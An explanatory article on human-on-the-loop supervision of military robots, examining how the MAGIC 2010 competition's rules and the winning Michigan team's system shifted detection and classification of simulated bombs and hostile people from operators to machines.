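# Human-on-the-loop control of military robots and the shift of threat identification to machines

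## What it means for a human to supervise rather than identify

In human-on-the-loop control, a machine works by itself while a person monitors it and can intervene. In military robotics, this is often paired with the idea that robots should do most of the threat identification and the person supervising them should do little. Threat identification means finding an object or a person and deciding whether it is dangerous, before anyone decides what to do about it.

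The final of MAGIC 2010, a robot competition sponsored by the US and Australian militaries, was a fairly pure case of humans supervising while machines identified threats. In November 2010, at a showground in Adelaide, Australia, small robots searched exhibition halls, corridors and open ground for simulated bombs and for people in red jumpsuits, who played hostile fighters. People in blue played civilians. Each team could use two operators. *Multi-Robot Teaming* (Lacaze, 2012), the third-placed team's final report, places them in a control tent with no view of the robots. The winners, from the University of Michigan, used fourteen robots, according to *Progress towards multi-robot reconnaissance and the MAGIC 2010 Competition* (Olson, Strom and colleagues). The U.S. Army's *Team Michigan wins worldwide robotics competition* describes the goal as robot teams that could work by themselves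 in dangerous situations and keep soldiers out of harm's way. In a real operation, soldiers would enter along streets that the robots had already searched.

### From sensing to action

Making a bomb safe with a robot takes six steps. A person or machine has to search the ground, detect an object, classify it as hostile or harmless, decide whether to act, act, and check that the action worked. The first three steps make up identification.

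The Adelaide contest separated detection from classification. The organisers supplied a data feed, meant to simulate one from an aircraft overhead, that gave people's positions but not whether they were friendly or hostile. Classifying them required a robot's camera to pick up the colour of their jumpsuits.

A person can be in, on, or out of the loop for any one of these steps. With a human *in the loop*, the machine cannot take the step until a person approves or commands it. With a human *on the loop*, the machine acts by itself while a person monitors it and can intervene. With a human *out of the loop*, nobody can intervene in time. *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control* (2023) bases the choice between approval and supervision largely on speed. Approval suits separate decisions with long gaps between them, such as planning a trajectory, while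 supervision suits work in which human decisions may come too slowly and not every action needs approval.

By those definitions, the Michigan system had people in all three positions at once. Humans were on the loop for the search, because planning software sent each robot to the edge of the known map and an operator could override it. They were effectively out of the loop when a robot had to avoid a bomb. A simulated bomb "detonated" if a robot came within 2.5 metres, and the link to the control station was too slow to guarantee that an operator could save the robot, so its own software had to spot the bomb and steer away. Suspected bombs then appeared as thumbnails on an operator's map, and the operator was back on the loop, able to correct a wrong label. Humans were in the loop for neutralising simulated bombs, because the competition's rules required an operator's approval before a robot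 could do this by shining a laser pointer at the bomb for 15 seconds. To neutralise a hostile person, two robots had to keep the person continuously in view for 30 seconds.

The last two steps, neutralising and checking, are harder to assign to either the human or the machine. Olson and colleagues write in one passage that bomb neutralisation was fully automated except for the approval, but in another that they never automated switching the laser on and off, so the operator had to do it. One of the team's displays opened a close-up view whenever a robot began to neutralise something, which at least let the operators watch.

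No single label is therefore fully accurate for this system. "On the loop" leaves out the operator's approval. I think "in the loop" is worse for anyone trying to work out who found the bomb, because the operator approved action against an object that software had already picked out. The operator can withhold approval when the software flags a harmless object as a threat, but a bomb that the software fails to flag never comes up for approval unless the operator notices it some other way.

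Firlej and Taeihagh (2020), in *Regulating human control over autonomous systems*, point out that a weapon's autonomy can differ at each stage of observing, orienting, deciding and acting, and between its four functions (trigger, targeting, navigation and mobility). A precision-guided munition moves and triggers by itself, but its targeting is not autonomous. The Samsung SGR-1 sentry gun uses motion detectors to find targets by itself, but its trigger is not autonomous. Both weapons combine human and machine work, but only in the sentry gun has identification passed to the machine.

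### Where the loop came from, and whether it helps

The vocabulary comes from supervisory control, a decades-old field of engineering research. *Society-in-the-Loop*, a 2017 paper on regulating AI, quotes the definition by Sheridan, one of the field's central figures. Under this definition, operators intermittently program a computer and continually receive information from it, while the computer itself closes the control loop.

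"Closing the loop" here means repeatedly reading the sensors, working out a correction and driving the motors. The person starts this process, reads the reports and occasionally changes the instructions.

*Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HCAI)* (2026) defines "on the loop" as supervisory control, which is close to what writers now mean by the phrase. *Society-in-the-Loop* (2017) instead describes the same monitoring and supervising as "in the loop". That older phrase once also covered what is now called "on the loop", and some writers still use it that way. *Integrating Artificial Intelligence into Weapon Systems* (2019) uses "on the loop" more broadly, for humans who mostly analyse and improve the machine's strategies offline, during training. Under the supervisory definition, these people are out of the loop once combat begins.

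Nearly all the practitioners interviewed for *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* (2026) agreed that a human in the loop is the current default, and many expected a move towards a human on the loop. The exception was a defence-surveillance case, where national law blocks the move by requiring human responsibility for lethal decisions. Such a law applies to the decision to act, and need not stop a machine from doing all the searching and classifying that comes before it.

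Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) argue in *Humanwashing* that describing someone as in, on or even next to the loop tells a reader little about control or oversight. Their title, coined by analogy with greenwashing, refers to invoking a human in the loop to make a system sound safe without disclosing what that human does. Part of the problem is that "in the loop" has two meanings. A colleague who keeps you "in the loop" sends you information and does not normally expect you to act. In a control loop, information flows in from sensors and instructions flow back out to the motors. An operator who sees every detection on a screen is in the loop in the first sense, even if they cannot change the outcome.

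They also doubt that adding a person reliably improves a decision. They cite Vaccaro and co-authors' survey of more than a hundred studies, in which combinations of human and AI did significantly worse than the better of the two alone. The losses occurred in decision tasks and in cases where the AI alone had outperformed the human. Sorting bombs from barrels is a decision task, so the finding is at least a warning, though a survey across many fields cannot establish how well operators work with robots.

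Wilson and colleagues direct their criticism at AI decision systems, the kind that advise or decide in healthcare or finance, and they grant that robots have real control loops. The criticism therefore does not apply to driving a robot. Identification is a less obvious case, because "that is a bomb" is an inference much like the ones they worry about. In the Michigan system, however, the operator had a return path in the strict sense, because rejecting a false detection made the software call off a robot already on its way to neutralise the object. Their demand for particulars still applies, since "on the loop" does not by itself specify what the people involved can see, when they can intervene, or whether the intervention has any effect.

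### One operator per robot

Armies wanted the change because their existing robots needed too many operators. Small remote-controlled robots were already being used against roadside bombs in Iraq and Afghanistan. Lacaze describes how an operator drove a single robot up to the suspect object, then manipulated and deactivated the bomb from a distance, using remote video that took the operator's complete attention. This method, called teleoperation, has a person direct each movement. It protected soldiers from the blast, but it required at least one operator for every robot and did not free that operator for other work.

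Sources differ slightly on the ratio of operators to robots. *Exploration and Mapping with Autonomous Robot Teams*, a later article on the Michigan system, gives the same figure as Lacaze, one or more operators per robot. Ferguson (2011), in *Defence Business*, puts the limit at two or possibly three robots per operator. Even at three per operator, a team of fourteen robots would need five operators. Ferguson also reports a US Army official's figure of about 5,000 military robots then in use with US forces in Afghanistan.

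Young and Kott (2016), in *A Survey of Research on Control of Teams of Small Robots*, give an example in which one-to-one control is useless. An infantry platoon clears a building and has to leave a squad behind to hold it, which weakens the platoon for the next building. If it leaves three to five robots and a few fixed sensors instead, the person in charge of them is probably a soldier on foot who is still fighting and can give them little attention.

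Self-driving robots alone would not solve this. If fourteen robots steer themselves but each sends its video to a person, somebody still has to search fourteen streams for bombs. Olson and colleagues ruled that out because of the load on the operators and the radio network. Increasing the number of robots per person therefore leads fairly directly to having machines identify threats. The machines were not necessarily ready for this. Young and Kott, surveying ways to detect enemies, say the main remaining problem is achieving an acceptable probability of detection at an acceptable rate of false alarms.

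Congress had added to the pressure by setting a target that one-third of US ground combat vehicles be unmanned by 2015. Olson and colleagues date the mandate to 2001, the fiscal year of the defence act that contained it. PRWeb's *Deadline Is Here for 2001 Congressional Mandate to DoD*, a vendor's press release, cites section 220 of that act, Public Law 106-398 of 30 October 2000. The military missed the target. According to Defense Daily's *Army UGVs Must Meet ‘Specific’ Roles, Official Says*, the Army's acquisition chief, Heidi Shyu, called it "pretty aggressive" and said it had proved too expensive and too technically difficult, although unmanned vehicles had been useful against roadside bombs.

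"Unmanned" is also a weaker requirement than "autonomous". A remote-controlled vehicle is unmanned, so an army could in principle move towards the target and still need a driver for every vehicle. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the Pentagon's research arm, treated autonomy as the key technology and sponsored races for self-driving cars in 2004, 2005 and 2007. Olson and colleagues credit those races with real advances in perception and planning, but add that the robots soldiers actually used were still almost always teleoperated.

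### A principle without an author

The idea that machines should look for the enemy before soldiers do is older than MAGIC. Discover's *autonomous snooping robots almost ready for the front line* describes an earlier contest to develop vehicles that could help identify enemy positions in a town before troops went in. The UK Ministry of Defence set aside £4.5 million for it. The further claim that the supervising human should do little of the identifying has no clear origin.

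Neither of two announcements about the MAGIC robotics competition specifies how much of the identifying a person may do. Butler (2010), in *DSTO & R&D*, writing from the Australian defence research organisation that co-ran the event, lists among its goals a better ratio of humans to vehicles and robot teams that work "with limited supervision by humans". The U.S. Army's *University-industry teams from US, Australia among 12 finalists in Worldwide Robotics Competition* comes closer, saying that the vehicles would autonomously carry out tasks "including classifying and responding to simulated threats".

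The principle is an inference from the competition's rules, which awarded points for neutralising threats and deducted them for the time operators spent interacting with the robots. A team would therefore lose points by having an operator search for bombs, but not by relying on a working detector. The inference is limited because the organisers penalised human identification without forbidding it, and left each team to decide how to divide detection between robots and people.

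The winners, Olson and colleagues, write of a human "in the loop" and count the absence of such humans among the failings of DARPA's races. Most of what they describe is a person overriding software that would otherwise carry on, which is on-the-loop control in the terms used above. They wanted a person there less for spotting bombs than because a commander often knows things that no robot's sensors can supply, such as what a human scout has just reported.

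## How the MAGIC 2010 rules penalised human involvement

MAGIC, the Multi Autonomous Ground-robotic International Challenge, was a joint project of Australia's Defence Science and Technology Organisation (DSTO) and the U.S. Army's Research, Development and Engineering Command. Butler writes that its goals included a better ratio of people to vehicles, faster development of unmanned vehicles, and a change in what engineers and soldiers thought such vehicles could do.

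The organisers launched the competition in July 2009 and received 23 entries from seven countries. According to Butler, a panel of robotics experts from the two defence departments shortlisted twelve teams, ten with funding and two self-funded. The panel visited all twelve in June and July 2010 to see demonstrations, and the organisers then announced five finalists. These were the universities of Michigan and Pennsylvania, the RASR team from Maryland, Cappadocia from Turkey, and MAGICian from Australia. The top three places carried research grants of $750,000, $250,000 and $100,000.

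The final took place on a 500-by-500-metre site at the Adelaide showground. Each team had three and a half hours and had to field at least three robots. Defense Update's *U.S. Teams Grab All Prizes at Magic 2010* counts 43 robots among the five teams, or just over four per operator if every team used the two operators it was allowed. Teams had aerial photographs and a short walk through the first part of the course, but had to discover most of the rest with their robots.

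Lacaze describes three phases of increasing difficulty. In the first, nothing hostile moved. Robots searched a maze of felt-covered boards, parked cars and fenced corridors for simulated bombs, which were canisters of a particular shape and colour. The organisers had also put out barrels in assorted colours as position markers, and these were likely to cause false alarms (harmless objects flagged as threats).

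The second phase added a sand pit and people walking in set patterns, some hostile and some civilian. The third added many more people and a sniper who could disable robots. Hostile people and civilians now crossed paths or walked side by side, and robots could neutralise a hostile person only when that person was alone. Teams therefore now had to know who was near a hostile person as well as who was hostile.

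### The rules on identification

Some rules made identification easier than it would be in a real town. The organisers gave teams pictures of the objects in advance, so no team had to build a detector for an unknown bomb. Olson and colleagues call the red and blue jumpsuits a reasonable simplification to make the perception task less difficult, and write that the contest was about autonomy more than perception. In the contest, a camera that could reliably tell red from blue would replace much of the judgement that war requires about who somebody is and what they intend.

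The simulated aerial feed helped less, since it did not distinguish hostile people from civilians. It came from a radio tracking system, which the organisers degraded so that it also lost people under trees and roofs, as a real aircraft would.

Getting close enough to see the colour of a jumpsuit was risky, because hostile people, like bombs, "detonated" when a robot came within 2.5 metres. The blast destroyed robots and killed civilians within 10 metres of a bomb or 5 metres of a hostile person. A robot that misclassified a hostile person as a civilian might drive too close and set off the explosion.

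If a civilian died in one of these explosions, the team lost all its points for that phase. Lacaze adds that a team could not complete the challenge if it accidentally neutralised a civilian, or even attempted a neutralisation within a set distance of one. Neither account makes clear whether a team that neutralised a civilian by mistake also lost all its points for the phase. Atyabi, Anderson and colleagues, members of the Australian team, say in *Magician Simulator* that the penalty for this mistake was far larger than the penalty for the interaction needed to call the robot off.

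The rules also required some human involvement. An operator had to approve a neutralisation before it took place, and Atyabi and colleagues describe a further requirement that robots send live images so that operators could check and correct the labels on objects. A team that wanted points for neutralising bombs could therefore reduce only what its operators did before and around the approval.

One rule in their account seems to require a human step between finding a bomb and dealing with it. The disruptors, the robots that carried the laser, could communicate only with the human operators, not with the sensor robots that searched for bombs. In practice the rule did little to prevent automation, because Michigan's control-station software sent disruptors towards newly found bombs by itself. So either the organisers relaxed the rule or they accepted a control-station computer as a go-between.

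### What counted as interaction

Teams lost points for interaction time, meaning operator input. Atyabi and colleagues give the only figure, reporting that teams were allowed 300 seconds for the entire challenge and were penalised for exceeding it. Olson and colleagues do not describe how the organisers measured interaction time.

Three hundred seconds is about 2.4% of three and a half hours, or 21 seconds for each of Michigan's fourteen robots over the whole mission. The 300-second figure may have changed before the final. Atyabi and colleagues were writing when the competition still had ten funded teams, and the organisers changed some rules later. They also give the length of the challenge as three hours rather than three and a half.

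According to *Exploration and Mapping with Autonomous Robot Teams*, an operator from Michigan, the winning team, later replayed the competition data and re-enacted his corrections to the robots' map, adding 175 links between parts of it. A limit of 300 seconds in total would have given him about 1.7 seconds for each link, with no time left to deal with bombs. Either the limit had changed, or Michigan probably exceeded it and took the penalty.

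Sources also differ on which actions were penalised. Defense Update says that teams lost points for the time they spent manipulating their robots manually, which would mean that correcting a label on a screen might have gone unpenalised. Crossman, Marinier and Olson's *A Hands-Off, Multi-Robot Display for Communicating Situation Awareness to Operators* says that the penalty covered interaction with any part of a team's system, including its control displays, and Atyabi and colleagues agree. This broader version is more credible than a news summary because both papers come from teams that had to design for the rule.

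Michigan responded by automating a display as well as the robots. The display moved its own viewpoint, and it opened and closed windows when something important happened, so nobody had to spend penalised time adjusting it.

The rules penalised human input but seem not to have penalised watching a screen. Atyabi and colleagues expected their two operators to "passively observe" throughout the challenge and to step in when the robots' autonomy failed. An operator could in principle watch a robot's video for ten minutes, notice a bomb, and be penalised only for the few seconds it took to mark it. The penalty discouraged operators from doing the searching themselves, and so did the fact that two people cannot watch many videos at once.

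This distinction may also explain a dispute about the controls. Ziesing (2010), in *DSTO & R&D*, reports a complaint by David Powers, MAGICian's team leader at Flinders University. His group had planned for operators to control the system by speech and a brain-computer interface, which could detect that an operator had registered an image or message. Powers said that new rulings disallowed the brain-computer interface and forced the team to use a keyboard and mouse. His account supports the claim that the organisers ruled out both technologies, but it is the report's only source for this, and the report includes no reply from the organisers.

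Powers could not explain the decision. The magazine guessed that the organisers wanted to compare finalists more easily. That is plausible, since an observer can time typing or clicking but would struggle to time somebody recognising a picture. A brain-computer interface could have let a person identify threats all day with almost no measurable interaction. Under the original rules, MAGICian might have left more of the identification to people and still had a low interaction time.

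### How other teams used their operators

Teams facing the same penalty divided the work differently. At Pennsylvania, the runner-up, one of the two operators validated objects full-time. According to Butzke, Daniilidis and colleagues (2011), in *University of Pennsylvania MAGIC 2010 Final Report*, software on each robot looked for large red regions in the camera images, scored them, and drew boxes around them. A message then prompted the operator to confirm what the object was. If the operator ignored it, the robots went on searching.

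A confirmed bomb appeared on the shared map, where the other operator could start neutralising it with one click. The software then sent the nearest disruptor to the bomb. When the disruptor arrived, the first operator checked its camera to confirm the target. Each bomb therefore needed at least three human inputs, even though no person had to find it or drive a robot to it.

The operator did more when dealing with moving people. Two sensor robots went to positions near the person's path, and the operator used their images to confirm who the person was. The cameras then followed the person automatically while the operator checked for civilians nearby, and neutralisation began only if the area was clear. Harming a civilian carried a penalty, so it was sensible to spend interaction time on these checks.

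MAGICian also relied on operators to confirm objects. In a conference paper published with that of Atyabi and colleagues, the team's engineers say they tuned the detection software to favour false alarms over misses, because an operator would be there to reject the false ones. Each false alarm took a moment to dismiss, which was a disadvantage under a time penalty. The team tried to limit this by having the robots share information about each object, so that an operator would not have to identify the same civilian twice.

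In both systems, the machine searched and proposed a label, and the person accepted or rejected it. At least in these two teams, the rules appear to have moved detection largely to machines, but classification only partly.

### Scores and final ranking

According to Olson and colleagues, a team's score depended on the quality of its map, the number of objects it neutralised, the amount of human interaction, and technical sophistication. *Exploration and Mapping* describes map quality and human assistance as the primary measures. Defense Update adds the time taken to complete the phases.

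None of these accounts gives the scoring weights. The obvious place to look is the organisers' paper on the scoring, *Evaluating autonomous ground-robots* (Jacoff, Kania and colleagues, 2012), but its abstract gives neither the weights nor the penalty for a second of interaction. The abstract describes an impartial, evidence-based scheme that rewarded the autonomy of single robots and of groups, and that the organisers used both to narrow the field and to rank the finalists. *Exploration and Mapping* adds that the performance data behind the result never became public.

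DefenceTalk, a defence news site, quotes the Australian parliamentary secretary for defence, David Feeney, as saying that the judges had to compare each team with "predetermined criteria". Fixed criteria still leave room for judgement. Technical sophistication can't be measured directly, so an outsider might not be able to reproduce the ranking even with published weights.

Michigan came first, Pennsylvania second and RASR third. The remaining places are less certain, because Ferguson puts Cappadocia fourth and MAGICian fifth, while *Exploration and Mapping* puts MAGICian fourth.

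Without the interaction times, the ranking cannot show whether Michigan won because its people did the least. *Exploration and Mapping* stresses the accuracy of Michigan's map as a notable difference from the other teams. The results also provide little evidence on the hardest identification problem, whether machines could be trusted to tell hostile people from civilians. The third phase, where the two groups walked together, would have provided the most evidence on this. However, Pennsylvania reports completing the first two phases and neutralising eight objects in all, and Michigan claims complete exploration of only those two phases.

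### When a penalty makes automation worthwhile

The model below uses invented numbers to illustrate the effect of the time penalty in principle. It does not reconstruct MAGIC's scoring.

If a person needs *t* seconds of input to identify an object, and the organisers deduct *p* points for each second, the team loses *t* × *p* points per object by using a person. If the machine's error rate is higher than the person's by *d*, and each error loses the team *L* points, the team loses an average of *d* × *L* extra points per object by using the machine. A team that wants the highest score should automate identification whenever *d* × *L* is smaller than *t* × *p*.

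Take a person who needs 20 seconds and a machine that errs 8 percentage points more often:

| Points deducted per second | Points lost per error | Cost of using the person | Cost of the machine's extra errors | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 10 | 1 | 0.8 | Machine |
| 0.03 | 10 | 0.6 | 0.8 | Person |
| 0.05 | 1,000 | 1 | 80 | Person |

In the first row, the team automates although it knows the machine is less accurate. Over a hundred objects, it accepts eight more mistakes, losing 80 points, to avoid an interaction penalty of 100 points. In the second row, the machine is the same but the organisers penalise human time less, so the person becomes the better choice. The two options lose the same number of points when the penalty is 0.04 points a second.

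The size of the penalty can therefore determine whether people or machines identify threats, regardless of which is better at it. A team may have automated the task only to avoid the penalty, which is the main reason for caution in treating MAGIC as evidence that machines *should* do it.

In the third row, an error takes 1,000 points off the score, as the loss of a civilian might. Using a person now loses far fewer points than automating, which would make sense only if the machine's error rate came within a tenth of a percentage point of the person's. A team facing both kinds of error should let software classify barrels and have a person look at anyone about to be neutralised.

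Under MAGIC's actual rule on civilians, a team forfeited whatever it had earned in that phase, not a fixed 1,000 points. A team doing well therefore had much more to lose than one doing badly. On points alone, the failing team had less reason to spend interaction time protecting civilians, an incentive no army would want.

The jumpsuits affect *d*, the loss from automating. When hostile people wear red and civilians wear blue, a simple colour detector may be nearly as good as a person, so *d* is small. If hostile people dressed like everyone else, *d* would probably be much larger, and the same penalty might no longer justify using the machine. The unknown scoring weights also matter. If neutralised objects counted for little compared with map quality, missing a bomb lost a team little, and even a poor detector could have been worth using.

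Teams could also reduce *t*. With the penalty at 0.05 points a second, using a person loses fewer points once a check takes less than 16 seconds. A display with a clear picture, a box around the suspicious object and a single button might make checks that fast, and Pennsylvania built roughly this. A penalty on human time therefore rewards better displays as well as better detectors.

A mixed system can lose fewer points than a machine or a person working alone. Suppose the software classifies a hundred objects and sends the 25 with the lowest confidence scores to a person, for a penalty of 25 points. If those 25 include six of the eight extra errors and the person corrects them, the remaining two add 20 points. The total penalty is 45 points, compared with 80 for the machine alone and 100 for the person alone. This result depends on the software giving low scores to the objects it misclassifies,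 and on the person correcting them. The person would not see a bomb that the software had classified as a barrel with a high confidence score.

An allowance such as the 300 seconds that Atyabi and colleagues describe changes the calculation again. A team could make fifteen 20-second checks without penalty, and a sensible team would use them where mistakes were most damaging. But the same 300 seconds also had to cover approvals, stuck robots and errors in the map. A team might therefore automate identification to free its operators for other work, even if its software was no better than before.

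### The contrast with the DARPA road races

The DARPA road races excluded human help. In 2004 and 2005 cars drove themselves along mountainous desert roads, and in 2007 they drove in an urban area among other moving vehicles. No vehicle had to respond to a commander during the run, a gap that Olson and colleagues criticised.

Rules that excluded human help could still leave someone able to stop a car. At MAGIC, Butzke and colleagues reused a safety system they had developed for the 2007 race. It monitored a signal from the control station and could pause a vehicle or cut its power if the link failed. But a person with only a stop button cannot correct a mistaken label or tell a vehicle where to look.

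In the model, a ban on human involvement is an unlimited penalty on human time. The team has to use the machine's perception however bad it is, and nobody learns which mistakes would have been worth a person's time to prevent. A finite penalty lets each team decide this for itself, and at MAGIC both Pennsylvania and MAGICian judged that confirming a threat was worth the penalty.

The races also gave the machines more help in other ways. Teams had detailed maps and aerial imagery, and *Exploration and Mapping* notes that the organisers supplied satellite-navigation waypoints marking safe roads. The cars had to notice obstacles and other traffic, but did not have to decide whether a pedestrian was an enemy. Olson and colleagues thought a fully autonomous version of the MAGIC mission was well beyond the technology of 2010. Banning human help would probably have forced the organisers to set an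 easier task, and one obvious way to do that would have been to remove the hostile people and civilians.

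## How the winning team split threat identification between robots and operators

The Michigan team left most of the bomb-finding to its robots, largely because fourteen of them explored at once, too many for people to search for bombs by watching video. Olson and colleagues committed early to a robot cheap enough to build 16 to 24 of, then cut the number as they learned the limits of their budget, hardware and algorithms. Each robot cost $11,500 and had a plywood chassis, lawn-mower wheels, a laptop, one colour camera and one laser scanner.

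### Why video would not work

The robots' long-distance radios shared a theoretical maximum of 115.2 kilobits per second and delivered less in practice. An equal split gives each robot about one kilobyte a second. At that rate, a fairly small compressed photograph of perhaps 20 kilobytes would take 20 seconds to send, and the robot could send nothing else in that time.

The robots also transmitted a small map of nearby obstacles almost every second. With a standard compression method, these maps alone would have used virtually all the bandwidth. The team wrote its own method, which predicted each pixel of a map from four of its neighbours and used most of its data for the pixels that differed from the prediction. This cut the average map from 378 bytes to 132. Only robots that an operator had selected sent camera images to the control station.

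The limit depended partly on the choice of radio. Pennsylvania used Wi-Fi, with some robots relaying the signal, and Butzke and colleagues describe each robot sending high-quality video to the control station. So Michigan's bandwidth argument applies mainly to Michigan's radios. Even with a faster link, though, its two operators could not have watched fourteen videos at once. *Exploration and Mapping with Autonomous Robot Teams* reports a related problem with an early version of the system, which had a separate map display for each robot. Operators could not effectively handle more than five or six robots that way.

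Even with one attentive operator per robot, the operators would have been too slow to keep the robots away from bombs. Suppose a robot drives at one metre a second and its camera first picks up a bomb five metres ahead (both figures are illustrative). The bomb "detonates" at 2.5 metres. That leaves two and a half seconds for the picture to reach the operator, the operator to recognise the bomb, and a command to travel back. If the picture alone takes 20 seconds to arrive, the robot is lost. The robots therefore needed their own bomb detectors to survive, and the operators could then use the detectors' output too.

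### How a robot found a bomb

The detector first examined shape. Each robot's laser scanner measured the distance to its surroundings, tilting up or down in a 1.25-second sweep that produced about 50,000 points. Software removed the ground points, which left the objects standing on the ground. It then sorted the remaining points into grid cells and joined cells of similar height into single objects, which helped it separate a barrel from a taller wall right behind it.

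Next, the software tested whether each object was roughly cylindrical. It measured the length and width of the tightest rectangle around the object as seen from above, the radius of the circle that best fitted its points, and how much of that circle's edge the scan covered. The scanner detects only the near side of an object, so from above a barrel appears as an arc, while a box appears as a straight edge or a corner. To fit the circle, the team used RANSAC, a standard technique that tries many circles, each based on a few randomly chosen points, and keeps the one that fits the most other points, so a few stray measurements have little effect.

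The team learned an acceptable range for each measurement from example scans, then widened the ranges by hand because it did not have exact samples of all the objects. Wider ranges flag more harmless objects but miss fewer bombs, which is a sensible bias because a robot might drive into a bomb it fails to detect.

The software checked colour after shape, and probably relied mainly on colour to tell dangerous cylinders from harmless ones. The course also contained the organisers' marker barrels, in assorted colours, and roughly cylindrical "toxic vats", which the robots also had to find. The software represented colour in YCrCb, which separates brightness from hue, so that a bomb in shadow would still appear about the right colour. The team set the acceptable colour range from photographs taken in various kinds of light.

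The robot also needed a photograph that showed the right object. It had a single camera with a limited field of view, and turning the camera towards an object could take a second or more. The camera would also have had to turn towards each of the laser's false alarms. So the team kept the camera panning all the time and stored its latest pictures. When the laser picked out a cylinder, the software retrieved the newest stored picture that showed the whole object and tested the object's colour in it.

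Operators received a suspected bomb only if it had passed both tests. This reduces false alarms, but a real bomb that fails either test does not reach them. Olson and colleagues give no detection rates, but suppose each test passed 95% of real bombs and the two tests failed independently. About 90% of real bombs would then pass both tests on any one sweep. A robot driving past a bomb would get several sweeps, so its overall chance of finding it should be better than 90% in this example.

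This method could not have recognised an unfamiliar kind of bomb. The software looked for a cylinder of a certain size and colour, which was enough at Adelaide because the teams knew in advance what to look for.

### From detection to neutralisation

A robot that detected a bomb steered around it without waiting for anyone. The control station also sent the bomb's position to the other robots so that they could avoid it without having detected it themselves. Each robot tracked its movements in its own coordinates, so the station supplied the conversion for each one.

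One of Michigan's two people, the sensor operator, was responsible for checking the machines' detections, which appeared on the operator's map as thumbnail pictures. By then, planning software had already sent a laser-carrying disruptor. The software kept idle disruptors spread evenly around the site to shorten their journeys. It sent them only along routes that other robots had already driven, because the rules did not allow disruptors to explore. Once the disruptor was in position, a person had to approve the neutralisation.

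This sequence gave the operator a smaller part in identification than the approval rule alone would suggest. Michigan's software acted on its own label immediately, and the operator had to stop it if the label was wrong. Pennsylvania's team sent a disruptor only after one operator had confirmed the object and the other had clicked on it. Both teams had a human in the loop for firing the laser, but only Pennsylvania had one in the loop for sending the disruptor, while Michigan's operator was on the loop at that stage.

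The other Michigan operator, the task operator, watched where the robots were going. This operator's console showed all the robots on one map, like a strategy computer game, and let the operator take over varying degrees of control. In full autonomy, software chose a robot's destination. In the team's "semi-autonomous" mode, the operator chose the destination and the robot worked out how to get there. The operator could also teleoperate a robot.

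Two other displays needed no input. One was a dashboard with a warning light for each kind of fault and spoken alerts about things like battery voltage. The other, SAGE, opened and closed its own windows. It opened one for each new object, neutralisation or civilian near something dangerous, up to four at a time. SAGE also drew rings around each dangerous object to show the distances at which it would trigger, would cause damage and could be neutralised. Markers for moving hostile people gradually faded after a sighting, so that operators would not assume they were still where a robot had last detected them.

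The competition judges found SAGE important in helping the operators manage their robots, according to Australian Defence Magazine's *details on magic winner*. Olson and colleagues thought their task console was highly efficient, but did no formal user studies to check.

### Moving people remained a manual job

The detector described above looked for stationary bombs and toxic vats. Hostile people were a separate problem, and Michigan automated much less of it.

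Telling hostile people from civilians depended on a robot's camera picking up the colour of their jumpsuits. Olson and colleagues write that robots could classify people "upon visual inspection", but they describe no software that did it. They also say they had not designed automatic tracking of moving hostile people. Most likely, an operator looked at the robot's camera image and supplied the label, although their account leaves some doubt.

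An operator also had to arrange the neutralisation by positioning two robots to watch a walking person from over ten metres away, while making sure that no civilian was in danger. The team valued autonomy partly because the other robots could keep exploring while the operator concentrated on this.

Sometimes even that was too risky, and the operators paused the entire team to keep robots from wandering too close to a hostile person. They still lost some robots that got too close. A robot could protect itself from a stationary bomb, but it depended much more on an attentive operator at the control station to protect it from moving people.

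### How well the system did

Michigan spent roughly 80 minutes on each of the first two phases and 40 minutes on the third. Olson and colleagues report the following results from the team's own logs, except for the share of time spent paused or idle, which is 100% minus their other two figures.

| | Phase 1 | Phase 2 | Phase 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stationary bombs neutralised | 5 of 6 | 5 of 6 | None reported |
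| Moving hostile people neutralised | None present | 2 of 2 | None |
| Distance driven in full autonomy | 59.4% | 78.7% | 15.6% |
| Distance driven to a destination set by an operator | 40.6% | 21.3% | 84.4% |
| Robots' time in full autonomy | 22.0% | 48.0% | 1.5% |
| Robots' time on tasks set by an operator | 21.1% | 18.9% | 10.9% |
| Robots' time paused or idle | 56.9% | 33.1% | 87.6% |
| Destinations set by the task operator | 405 | 267 | 142 |
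| Pause commands | 60 | 68 | 21 |
| Commands to neutralise a bomb | 7 | 4 | 0 |
| Commands to neutralise a person | 0 | 9 | 3 |

The team neutralised ten of the twelve bombs in the first two phases. Olson and colleagues do not explain what happened with the other two. The detector may have missed them, no robot may have come near them, or a disruptor may have failed to reach them. In phase 1 the robots' wheels slipped on the smooth ramps of a maze, and the operators never explored all of it, so a bomb may have been in the unexplored part. Ten out of twelve is therefore a result for the whole system, including the driving, the radios and the operators, and cannot be turned into a detection rate. The team also published no count of false alarms.

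In phase 2, the team neutralised five bombs, but the operators issued only four commands to neutralise them. The planning software seems to have started at least one of the neutralisations itself and needed only an operator's approval.

Phase 3 went badly from the start. A hostile person and a civilian were both walking near the entrance, so the team had to catch the hostile person away from the civilian. The operators kept most of the robots in a safe area while they tried to move pairs of them into position, but time ran out before they succeeded. Olson and colleagues describe the situation as too strategically challenging for their system. The problem seems to have been timing and coordination rather than recognising who was hostile, so the team might have failed even with perfect software for classifying jumpsuits.

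The team never used its remote-control mode in the competition. The robots were less busy than the distance they covered suggests. They stood still for more than half of their combined time in phase 1 and almost 88% of it in phase 3. Some of this was deliberate, since the operators released the robots in waves and left them idle once a phase had little left to explore.

Olson and colleagues compare the shares of distance and time to argue that the software assigned tasks about as effectively as people did. Full autonomy accounted for 51% of the robots' moving time and 59% of the distance they covered in phase 1, and for 72% of the time and 79% of the distance in phase 2. This comparison puts the operators at a disadvantage because they usually stepped in when a robot was stuck or in difficult terrain, while robots in easy places kept going with almost no supervision.

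### Where the operators' effort went

The sensor operator only helped repair the map and, very occasionally, confirmed an object. This is the best evidence that Michigan's machines did most of the bomb identification. It is weaker evidence that they did it well, because the log would look the same whether the operator checked every thumbnail and found it correct or accepted the labels without looking properly, a tendency known as automation bias.

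The map needed correcting because the robots lost track of where they were. A robot estimated its movement partly from its turning wheels, so if it caught on a kerb or a cable conduit and the wheels kept spinning, the estimate showed movement that had not happened. Software corrected many such errors by matching laser scans. When two scans appeared to show the same place, it added a link between them and adjusted the map to fit. But buildings contain many similar corridors, and a link between two different places that looked alike could distort the whole map.

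A distorted map also made threats harder to handle. Robots used the map to avoid bombs that others had found, and disruptors used it to reach those bombs. Early in phase 1, one robot's error distorted the entire map, and the operators had to pause every robot while they fixed it. In phase 2, a false link caused a similar problem.

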